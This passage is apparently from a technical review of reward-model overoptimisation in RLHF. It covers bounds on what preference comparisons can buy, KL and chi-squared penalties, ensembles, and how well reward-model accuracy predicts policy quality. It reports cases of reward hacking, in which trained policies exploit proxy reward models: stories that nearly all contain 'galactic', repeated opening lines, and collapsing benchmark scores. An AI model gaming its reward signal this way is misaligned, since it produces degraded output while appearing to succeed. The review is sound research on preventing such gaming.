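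The example also shows that the choice of comparisons can matter more than their number. Ten more labels on B and C would cut the chance of a wrong sign from 27% to about 5%, while 10,000 more on A and B would not change it. When a learner can request new labels, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover worst.

A pessimistic policy avoids unfamiliar responses, so it will miss good ones among them until somebody compares them more often. The theorem is also hard to apply to language models. It assumes that the reward is linear in features fixed in advance, and the extension to nonlinear rewards has an error term that does not vanish with more data. Zhu and colleagues say the pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks. They point instead to the usual practice of keeping the policy close to the initial one,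 and offer their analysis as a reason for it.

### A ceiling on what M comparisons can buy

Zhu and colleagues show how fast a policy can approach the best one. Aouad and colleagues ask how much a policy can gain at most from M comparisons, whatever reward model or training method the developer uses.

Their model has a large universe of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible, meaning a candidate answer, with probability p. The initial policy chooses among admissible responses without regard to reward, so its average gold reward is μ. Someone then picks M pairs to compare, without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. The optimised policy sees the labels and the prompt and chooses a response. If its average KL divergence from the initial policy is at most K,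 then

gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof bounds the gain twice, once using K and once using M.

The first bound rests on a standard inequality. The average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution, plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the second. Let the first distribution be the optimised policy, the second the initial policy, and f a positive number t times the reward above μ. Rewards under the initial policy are normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, and

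t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The second bound comes from counting responses, of which M pairs contain at most 2M. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others does not raise the reward on average. Only about 2pM of the compared responses are admissible for a given prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The average of exp(t × reward above μ) for that best response is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2), where the 1 allows for falling back on an average response. Taking logarithms gives the same inequality as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Both arguments hold whether or not the labels are noisy.

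The table shows the ceiling for three values of p. The amount of comparison data starts to limit optimisation when the divergence K reaches log(1 + 2pM). The last column gives the number of best-of-n draws needed to reach this divergence.

| p | Comparisons | Ceiling on gain, in standard deviations | KL at which data bind, in nats | Best-of-n draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 13 |
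| 0.001 | 200,000 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 200,000 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 11,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 200,000 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 110,000 |

The number of comparisons, M, and how widely each one applies, p, affect the ceiling on optimisation only through their product, pM. Making each comparison apply ten times as widely therefore raises the ceiling as much as collecting ten times the data. At p = 0.01, a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only half.

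These values of p are illustrative. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts, and do not estimate it. The formula gives only an upper bound. They show that a gain of the same order is possible by choosing about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once, but this guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. At p = 0.01, that means at least 80,000 comparisons. With 200,000 comparisons, this method ranks 632 responses, of which about six are admissible for a typical prompt. Choosing the best of those gains about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with an upper bound of 4.1. The theory therefore doesn't establish that any method can get near the upper bound with small datasets, where the limit matters most.

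The model also does not explain overoptimisation by itself. In their proof, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared scores μ. Average proxy reward then equals average gold reward for every policy, and optimising too hard wastes effort but does not lower gold reward. Gold reward falls in practice because real reward models give some unfamiliar responses very high scores.

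The bound depends most on the assumption of independence, which means that a label on one response carries no information about similar responses. In the linear model of Zhu and colleagues, a label on one invented citation changes the score of every response that contains one, so a few thousand well-chosen comparisons could determine the reward for every response if there were few features. Real reward models fall between these two cases. The more they generalise correctly, the less literally the second half of the bound applies.

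### The experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues then tested whether real reward models follow the same pattern. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and grouped these into 300 pairs per prompt, which the 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, used each proxy to select responses to 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192.

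For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, they fitted four curves to the results from ten dataset sizes, each with a free intercept and slope. The square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M 99.0%, the square root of M 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%. Returns to data clearly diminish fast. The close fit from 600 comparisons upwards also makes a threshold unlikely, such as the one near 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found with much older models.

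The evidence for the square root is weaker. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, paired tests found no significant difference between log M and its square root, and with noisy labels log M fitted very slightly better. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the square root fitted better. The two are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. When scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. Distinguishing them would take far more data. Under the square root, another hundredfold increase would add 59% of the rise seen so far, compared with 74% under log M.

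The square-root curve also fit less closely with noisy labels, which are closer to what developers have. It explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, compared with the 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract. Aouad and colleagues suggest that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

Three features of the design affect how far the result applies to scarce data. First, the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts and kept 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest dataset covers only two prompts. A developer with 600 comparisons would normally spread them over hundreds of prompts and might well get a better reward model, which would flatten the curve. Second, the researchers found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer cannot do. Third, they fitted the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurred, so they tested their advice to let K grow with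 log(pM) less directly than the law itself.

The experiment also doesn't test the mechanism in the proof. No response appeared in more than one pair, so each label shows only that one response beat one other. Under the model's assumptions, such labels support a gain of at most 0.56 standard deviations, however many there are. The responses to the test prompts were all new, so strictly the model allows no gain on them. Any gain the proxies made came from generalising between similar responses. The law is best read as a regularity suggested by a simple model and then observed in a richer setting. The gold rewards were also not quite normally distributed. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions all had a longer tail on the low side.

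Finally, Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy or ask people to judge responses. They name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test. Their second optimisation method, exponential tilting, reweights the 8,192 sampled responses according to their proxy rewards, which imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. But unlike a trained policy, it can't produce a response outside the sample, and its KL divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats.

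### Does a KL penalty help?

If the preference data support optimisation only within a limited distance of the initial policy, the obvious remedy is to limit how far the policy moves. Developers usually do this with a KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the standard version, in which training applies the penalty at every token but the reward model's score only at the last one.

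Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward followed the same curve against KL divergence whatever the penalty's strength. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. A stronger one made the policy settle earlier on the curve but did not give a higher gold reward at the same divergence. It did raise the proxy reward there, which widened the gap between the two rewards. They set the penalty to zero in their other experiments because of this result, though it may depend on their training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the drift from the initial policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

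In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the penalty alone by using PPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a single proxy reward model. In the proxy's training data, 25% of the labels were wrong. Eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the final gold reward.

A penalty can keep a policy from being optimised too far, but the developer still has to find the limit. The formula from Aouad and colleagues helps only partly, because p is unknown, but it does suggest how the limit should change with the number of comparisons. When 2pM is large, ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by log 10, or 2.3 nats, whatever the value of p. A developer who found by testing that 4 nats worked best with 2,000 comparisons might try about 6.3 nats with 20,000. This applies more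 naturally to best-of-n sampling than to PPO, which needs much more KL divergence for a similar improvement.

### Penalising rare responses more heavily

One weakness of KL divergence is that it depends only on the logarithm of how many times as likely a response has become. In the earlier example, a policy that wrote only the one-in-1,000 bad response had a KL divergence of just 6.9 nats. The chi-squared divergence, written χ², uses the ratio itself. It averages this ratio over the optimised policy's responses and subtracts one, which gives 999 for the same policy.

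Chi-squared divergence has a direct connection to the reward model's errors. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the initial policy's responses, which are the ones that comparisons cover. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the optimised policy's responses is at most

ε √(1 + χ²)

KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. For best-of-n sampling, 1 + χ² equals n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. If ε = 0.1 and n = 16, policy regret is at most 2 × 0.1 × √8.26, or 0.57, which leaves most of the 1.77 that perfect selection gains in the bell-curve example. With 1,000 draws, the bound rises to 4.5, more than the 3.2 that perfect selection would gain.

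The bound provides a second reason to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If ε falls in proportion to 1/√M, as it usually does when the reward model can represent the true reward and the data cover the initial policy's responses, then n can grow in proportion to M without weakening the guarantee. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling grows with log n, so the budget can grow with log M. Aouad and colleagues derive the same rule by assuming independent rewards, but this argument does not require that assumption.

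Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies a response's probability by an exponential function of its score. Under a chi-squared penalty, the multiplier rises linearly with the score and falls to zero for responses that score badly enough. Suppose the one-in-1,000 response scores 5 and everything else scores 0. With a KL penalty, the bad response makes up 13% of the policy's output at a coefficient of 1 and 96% at a coefficient of 0.5. With a chi-squared penalty, the figures are 0.35% and 0.6%. The two coefficients are not on the same scale, but the KL result is far more sensitive to its coefficient. The chi-squared penalty shares a drawback with Zhu and colleagues' method, which is that it would limit the rare response just as much if that response were truly excellent.

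Pessimistic best-of-n sampling applies the same caution when selecting responses. The developer draws n responses, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each one's score, and keeps the response with the highest adjusted score. Aouad and colleagues cite 2025 work by Audrey Huang and others, on coverage in best-of-n sampling, among such remedies. Any such method needs an estimate of where the reward model is uncertain, most commonly from an ensemble.

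### What ensembles add

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. If they disagree about a response, the comparisons probably did not settle its reward. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores for each response in three ways:

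- The mean of the scores, which is not pessimistic.
- The lowest score.
- The mean minus a multiple of the variance between the scores.

The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. In most experiments the proxies trained on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, with 25% of the labels deliberately reversed.

For best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, or 8.4 nats, neither pessimistic method showed any overoptimisation. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the final gold scores of all three ensembles were about 30% above the average single reward model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% above it when they were noisy. These percentages depend on where the gold scale's zero lies, so the win rates are easier to interpret. The win rates, all measured with noisy labels, are the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the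 ensemble's final response higher than a single reward model's.

| Method | Proxy size | Mean of five | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With best-of-n sampling, most of the benefit came from averaging, which cancels some of the noise in individual reward models. Pessimism added between 0.4 and 3.6 points. With PPO, pessimism added seven or eight points, although the PPO figures are less certain, with standard deviations of more than three points. The larger gain fits the coverage argument, because PPO moves the policy further from the compared responses. The variance between the five reward models fits it too. It grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO optimised their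 mean with noisy labels, but rose by only about 20% when training penalised it.

Pessimism alone did not remove overoptimisation under PPO. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, one-twentieth of what a single reward model needed, removed it with no notable loss of gold reward, and the policy stayed stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. The two remedies seem to work better together than either does alone. Coste and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and found that an ensemble improved results beyond the gains from more comparisons.

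They observed that, among five 44-million-parameter reward models trained on the same clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, and five models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result counts against Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust.

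An ensemble reveals uncertainty only when its members disagree. In the example with invented citations, five reward models trained on the same data would all learn from the same misleading label and overrate A. Training each on a different random sample of the comparisons would expose the error more often, since some samples would leave that label out. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because training on less data made the reward models worse, a trade-off that is harsher when comparisons are scarce. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that the members of real ensembles share errors.

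The members of ensembles that need less compute probably share more errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares an ensemble of three separate reward models with a single reward model that has three output layers. Under PPO, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, both approaches reached similar gold rewards and avoided the decline seen with an ordinary single reward model. But the three output layers use the same internal representation of a response, so their scores can't differ because of anything that representation leaves out.

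### A test with a 2026 model

These experiments used small policies by current standards. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model against preference reward models for clinical counselling and for creative writing. They judged the result on outside benchmarks. In both tasks, the proxy reward kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. By the end of 200 training steps, the counselling score had dropped from 3.69 to 3.37 and the writing score from 58.9 to 54.8. Almost all of the final policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

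They addressed this by adding information about the responses the policy had started to write, instead of keeping the policy close to its initial version. Every five steps, a second language model read a sample of recent responses with their scores and could write a penalty for an undesirable habit that the reward model seemed to favour. Another model then checked every response against the current list of penalties, and each match reduced the reward by 0.5 points. With these penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80, and the writing score peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5.

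Stopping training at the best checkpoint would have avoided the decline, but even the final policies trained with penalties beat that checkpoint in both tasks. This is consistent with the comparisons setting a limit, because the penalties added judgements that the comparisons did not contain. Baldo and colleagues did not vary the number of comparisons in these runs, so the results do not show how much of the decline was due to scarce data. When they retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, the policy still learned to exploit it.

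## Does held-out accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

Held-out accuracy usually predicts policy quality for best-of-n sampling, as long as the reward models differ widely in accuracy. For reinforcement learning, it distinguishes bad reward models from decent ones, but it doesn't reliably show which of the decent ones will train the best policy. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers score several reward models on a test set, optimise a policy against each, and check whether the more accurate reward models produce better policies.

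Studies usually report this relationship as a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the data points follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. A negative value here means that more accurate reward models tended to produce worse policies.

### Ten reward models with reversed labels

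In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) kept nearly everything fixed except the quality of the labels. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same comparisons, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The initial policy was also that Llama 3 model.

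For each pair, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on a public test set of 2,733 prompts. They also measured the policy's share of the possible gain, which is the gold reward gained by optimising against the proxy divided by the gold reward gained by optimising against the gold model with the same settings. The Spearman correlation between agreement and share of possible gain was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty.

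The paper's abstract calls this a weak correlation, which seems harsh. The stronger evidence against accuracy as a predictor is that proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different losses. The most accurate proxy also often failed to produce the best policy. The average of one divided by its policy's rank was 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for PPO, compared with the 0.5 it would have been if that proxy had always produced the second-best policy.

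The scatter also shows that the errors were not the simple noise of the bell-curve example, in which accuracy determines the regret and gold reward never falls. When the reward model with no reversed labels served as gold, gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. But when a reward model with 15% of its labels reversed served as gold, gold reward fell under nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case.

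Wen and colleagues then looked for a better way to test the reward models. With five responses per prompt instead of two, the correlation for plain accuracy rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The best measure they tried on the longer rankings reached 0.677 and 0.688, respectively. These gains are modest, about one standard deviation of the two-response results, and ranking five responses takes more labels. When they fixed the number of simulated, noisy comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n sampling, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no clear benefit for PPO.

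Calibration error was a much worse predictor of the policy's results, with correlations of only 0.17 and 0.06, even though calibration is closer than accuracy to what a guarantee on regret requires. One reason may be that a reward model can be well calibrated and still useless. If it gives every response the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that the first response in each pair is preferred, which is correct on average if the order of the responses is random.

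How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on which responses the test compared. The most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n sampling, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimises more aggressively, so the reward model has to be accurate on better responses. When they drew the test responses from the model they were about to optimise, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling and rose to 0.65 for PPO. But those responses came from the initial policy, so this did not test on-policy accuracy later in training.

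### Best-of-n sampling is easier to predict than PPO

Two experiments in *RewardBench 2* show the same contrast with far more reward models. Its test set has 1,865 prompts, most of which are unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response from four.

In the first experiment, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example responses but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven public benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The reward models' accuracy on the new test set had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average benchmark score of the responses they chose. Most of these benchmarks check answers against known solutions, so this result hardly depends on a gold reward model that might share the proxies' mistakes.

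The second experiment used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The initial policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the test set produced policies about as good as the DPO version, even though their accuracy varied by nearly 19 points. The researchers note that Hamish Ivison and colleagues found much the same in 2024.

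This flatness may come partly from how the researchers scored the policies. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from runs with a variety of settings. A policy that reached 60 and then collapsed would therefore look as good as one that stayed at 60. Developers who can evaluate many checkpoints can also avoid a collapse by choosing the best one. For anyone else, the experiment probably understates how much the choice of reward model matters.

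Accuracy was misleading for some of the 17 reward models. Policies were much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different models, and worse to a lesser degree when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Some reward models with top scores on the test set often failed to improve the policy at all. The researchers saw the same drop in policy quality with a weaker KL penalty, and other reward-model benchmarks did not predict it either.

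The coverage argument predicts the effect of the prompts. The effect of the starting model is harder to explain, because one group of reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy was Tulu 3 SFT, and both derive from the same pretrained Llama model. *RewardBench 2* recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself. A developer with few preference comparisons is most tempted to borrow a finished reward model, but for PPO, its benchmark score is weak evidence that this will work.

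Wen and colleagues also found that as they replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results steadily weakened, while the correlation with best-of-n results changed less. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. They suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another when a single policy trains on all of them.

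### When the more accurate reward model trains the worse policy

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones did. The reward models scored answers to questions for relevance, factuality and completeness, and were based on Longformer, a 2020 language model for long documents. One possible reason for the result is that a less accurate reward model can have higher reward variance. Policy-gradient training learns from the gap between each response's score and the expected score, so scores that vary more widely can give it a stronger signal. The experiment used a single dataset and an old type of reward model, so it shows that a more accurate reward model can train a worse language model, but not how often this happens.

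In 2024, Evan Frick and colleagues also compared reward-model metrics with the quality of policies trained with DPO. Raychev and colleagues cite this work as evidence that accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor predictor of policy quality. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that the DPO training used static data, so it did not show how the reward models would perform as the policy changed.

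In a newer and broader test, Shang and colleagues chose 13 reward models with a wide range of *RewardBench 2* scores and used each to train four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They optimised with RLOO and averaged three runs for each combination. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model, both to judge the policies and to decide which response in each test comparison was better.

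They also proposed harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, while the policy's responses to that prompt average 0.7. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because policy-gradient training generally makes responses with below-average scores less likely, so the policy is unlikely to learn the rejected response. Calculating harm-aware accuracy requires sampling from the policy, but no further human labels.

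Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually sacrificed less gold reward. But its Spearman correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting the comparisons by how likely the policy was to write the responses didn't consistently help. The researchers found similar trends with other prompts, with another gold reward model, and with a GPT model as the judge.

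These figures are low for a test that should have favoured accuracy, because the test comparisons used the policies' training prompts and the same gold model judged both the reward models and the policies. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on *RewardBench 2* instead, it was much less predictive. They suggest that benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and responses, and that a ranking contains only coarse information about the true reward, which would limit any metric built on rankings.

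*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each comparison pairs two responses of good general quality, one that meets the user's criteria and one designed not to. The researchers optimised a very small policy (0.5 billion parameters) against six reward models, and a 32-billion-parameter language model judged the results by the user's criteria. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' accuracy on the benchmark and these judgements was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO.

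Based on these results, the paper calls its benchmark a faithful predictor. They are better than the correlations for two earlier personalised test sets, which were between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand comparisons. That makes each reward model's accuracy fairly certain, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

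### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models often write out their reasoning, so researchers can check whether a correct verdict was reached for a good reason. Lai and colleagues give the example of two responses to someone whose presentation went terribly, one comforting and one clinical. A reward model might rightly choose the comforting response, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists without becoming more comforting.

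In one study, the accuracy of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three test sets. Each was then used to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with PPO. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average benchmark score kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, a set of human-labelled comparisons, RRM-32B's reasoning missed the decisive difference between the responses in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

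Lai and colleagues therefore defined a fidelity score, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the right verdict and its reasoning matches a reference explanation. They trained more reward models, used each to optimise the same policy, and measured the resulting policies by their average score on eight benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, where reward-model accuracies ranged only from 73% to 76%, the policies' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.366 with accuracy and 0.947 with the fidelity score. The contrast was similar on the other two test sets.

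The low correlation for accuracy depends almost entirely on RRM-32B. The paper doesn't state how many reward models the calculation covers, but using seven reproduces five of the six published correlations almost exactly, on the assumption that the policy trained with RRM-32B averaged about 54.8. Without RRM-32B, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality on HelpSteer3 rises from 0.37 to 0.81, while the correlation for the fidelity score falls from 0.95 to 0.90. On the other two test sets, the correlation for accuracy rises to about 0.65 when RRM-32B is excluded.

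RRM-32B is a legitimate data point, and a developer would want a metric to catch this kind of failure. But the results fit a different reading from the paper's. Accuracy may have been a reasonable guide for six of the reward models and a badly misleading one for the seventh.

The case for the fidelity score has other weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' reasoning matched them, although its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 53 verdicts. Two of the seven reward models had been trained specifically to match reference explanations of this kind, and they produced the two best policies. In one comparison without them, the reward model with the lower fidelity score produced a slightly better policy. Training Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts lowered its fidelity score by 4 to 8 points on the three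 test sets, but the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with the original Qwen3-14B.

### Do gains in accuracy survive policy training?

Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of generative reward model for creative writing, one that gives only a verdict and one that reasons first. Both learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of human-written stories. The reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

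The researchers then used the reward models to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. They gave the policies Elo ratings based on comparisons scored by the gold model. In seven of eight matched settings, the less accurate, answer-only reward model produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average advantage was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. In five of the eight settings, the advantage was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

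The answer-only models were trained to imitate the gold model's verdicts, whereas the reasoning models were trained with GRPO, so the reversal may be due to the difference in training method rather than the reasoning itself.

The gold model may also have favoured the answer-only models. Like them, it gives verdicts without reasoning and was trained by the same method. Raychev and colleagues checked two of the eight settings with a different language model as the judge. In one, an Elo advantage of 135 points implied that the policy trained with the answer-only model would win about 69% of comparisons, but it won 17 of 40. In the other, an advantage of 269 points implied about 82%, and it won 25 of 40. The second judge was a model from the same family rather than a person, so these results don't settle which policies were better, but they make the reversal much less certain.

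Larger gains in accuracy did improve the policy to some extent. GRPO training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's agreement with the gold model from 60% to 83%, and the policy trained with it reached a peak rating of 803, higher than the peak of the policy trained with the original model. But its rating fell to 501 by the end, below the other policy's 542. The trained answer-only model kept its advantage over its original version throughout.

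Larger policies also peaked earlier. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge, the largest policy peaked at about step 130 and the next largest at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended at roughly step 460. As in the 2020 experiment with summaries, a single accuracy figure would not have been enough to decide when to stop training.

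Highly rated checkpoints could also produce repetitive writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint trained with an answer-only model had the same opening line.

### Why the results disagree

The correlations in the table differ widely between experiments. Spearman and Pearson correlations are not strictly comparable, but the gaps between most rows are larger than the choice of coefficient would explain.

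| Source | Reward models | Policy | Optimiser | Judge of quality | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama 3, 8B | Best-of-n | The other reward models in turn | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama 3, 8B | PPO | The other reward models in turn | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 | Tulu 3, 8B | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 (Pearson) |
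| *RewardBench 2* | 17 | Tulu 3, 8B | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Flat from 49.8% to 68.5% accuracy |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Qwen3, 8B | PPO | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 (Pearson) |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Four models, 1B to 3B | RLOO | Gold reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (Spearman) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Best-of-16 | 32B language model with user criteria | 0.26 (Spearman) |
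| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | PPO | 32B language model with user criteria | 0.37 (Spearman) |
| Raychev and colleagues | 10 | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Online DPO | 32B gold reward model | More accurate type worse in 7 of 8 settings |

A narrow range of accuracies weakens the correlation between accuracy and policy quality. Suppose the correlation is 0.87 across a wide range of reward models. In a group whose accuracies vary only a third as much, with the same scatter around the regression line, it falls to 0.51. With a fifth of the variation, it falls to 0.33.

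Moving from the bottom to the top of the 73% to 76% accuracy range on HelpSteer3 should improve the policy only slightly. In the bell-curve example, best-of-16 sampling gains 1.17 standard deviations of gold reward at 73% accuracy and 1.29 at 76%. Other differences between the reward models could easily hide an improvement that small. So could measurement error, since an accuracy near 75% measured on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.4 points. But a narrow range can't explain the flat PPO results in *RewardBench 2*, which span 19 points of accuracy, or the low correlations that Shang and colleagues found among reward models chosen to differ widely.

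Most of the samples are also very small. With 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. With seven, an observed correlation of 0.37 has an interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. A single unusual reward model can therefore change the conclusion, as RRM-32B did. The estimate from 113 reward models is much more precise, with an interval from about 0.82 to 0.91, although many of those models had similar starting points and training data. The 90 pairs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues come from only ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent pairs would.

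The choice of judge can raise or lower the measured correlation between accuracy and policy quality. Wen and colleagues used gold reward models with the same base model and training prompts as the proxies. The gold models probably shared many of the proxies' mistakes, which would make accuracy look more useful than it is. Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid this problem but measure only part of what people want. A policy may improve on them for reasons that have little to do with preferences, or fail to improve because it was already good at the task. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the initial policy was already strong in mathematics and coding, and most of the gains came from three benchmarks of general conversation.

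The optimiser also explains some of the pattern. The highest correlations in the table are for best-of-n sampling, which can only choose among responses that the initial policy generates. Reinforcement learning can move the policy to responses unlike those in the test set, and its result also depends on the starting model, the prompts and when training stops. The personalised benchmark is an exception, with a slightly higher correlation for PPO (0.37 versus 0.26), but six reward models are too few for that difference to be meaningful.

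### Comparisons within one reward model

Most of these experiments compare reward models from different developers. The models differ in size, starting model, data source and training method, and any of these can affect the policy without changing accuracy much. A low correlation among such models means that a developer can't safely choose one by its benchmark score, but the developer's own reward model might still benefit from more preference data. Only experiments that train the same reward model on different amounts of data can isolate the effect of scarcity.

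The experiment with reversed labels comes fairly close to this. Reversing 15% of the labels at random leaves each comparison with at most about half as much information about the reward, which resembles halving the dataset. Unlike a smaller dataset, though, it does not reduce the coverage of the comparisons. The experiment's correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 are among the better ones in the table, which suggests that accuracy works better for tracking one reward model as its data improve than for choosing between unrelated ones.

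Raychev and colleagues also compared seven checkpoints from the training of a single reward model, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its agreement with the gold model rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the policy trained with the step-250 checkpoint was better than the one trained with the step-300 checkpoint. They present this as a matter of training time, but the later checkpoint had probably also been trained on more data. At 16 prompts per step, 300 steps would have used at most 4,800 comparisons, well short of one pass through a dataset of more than 20,000 pairs.

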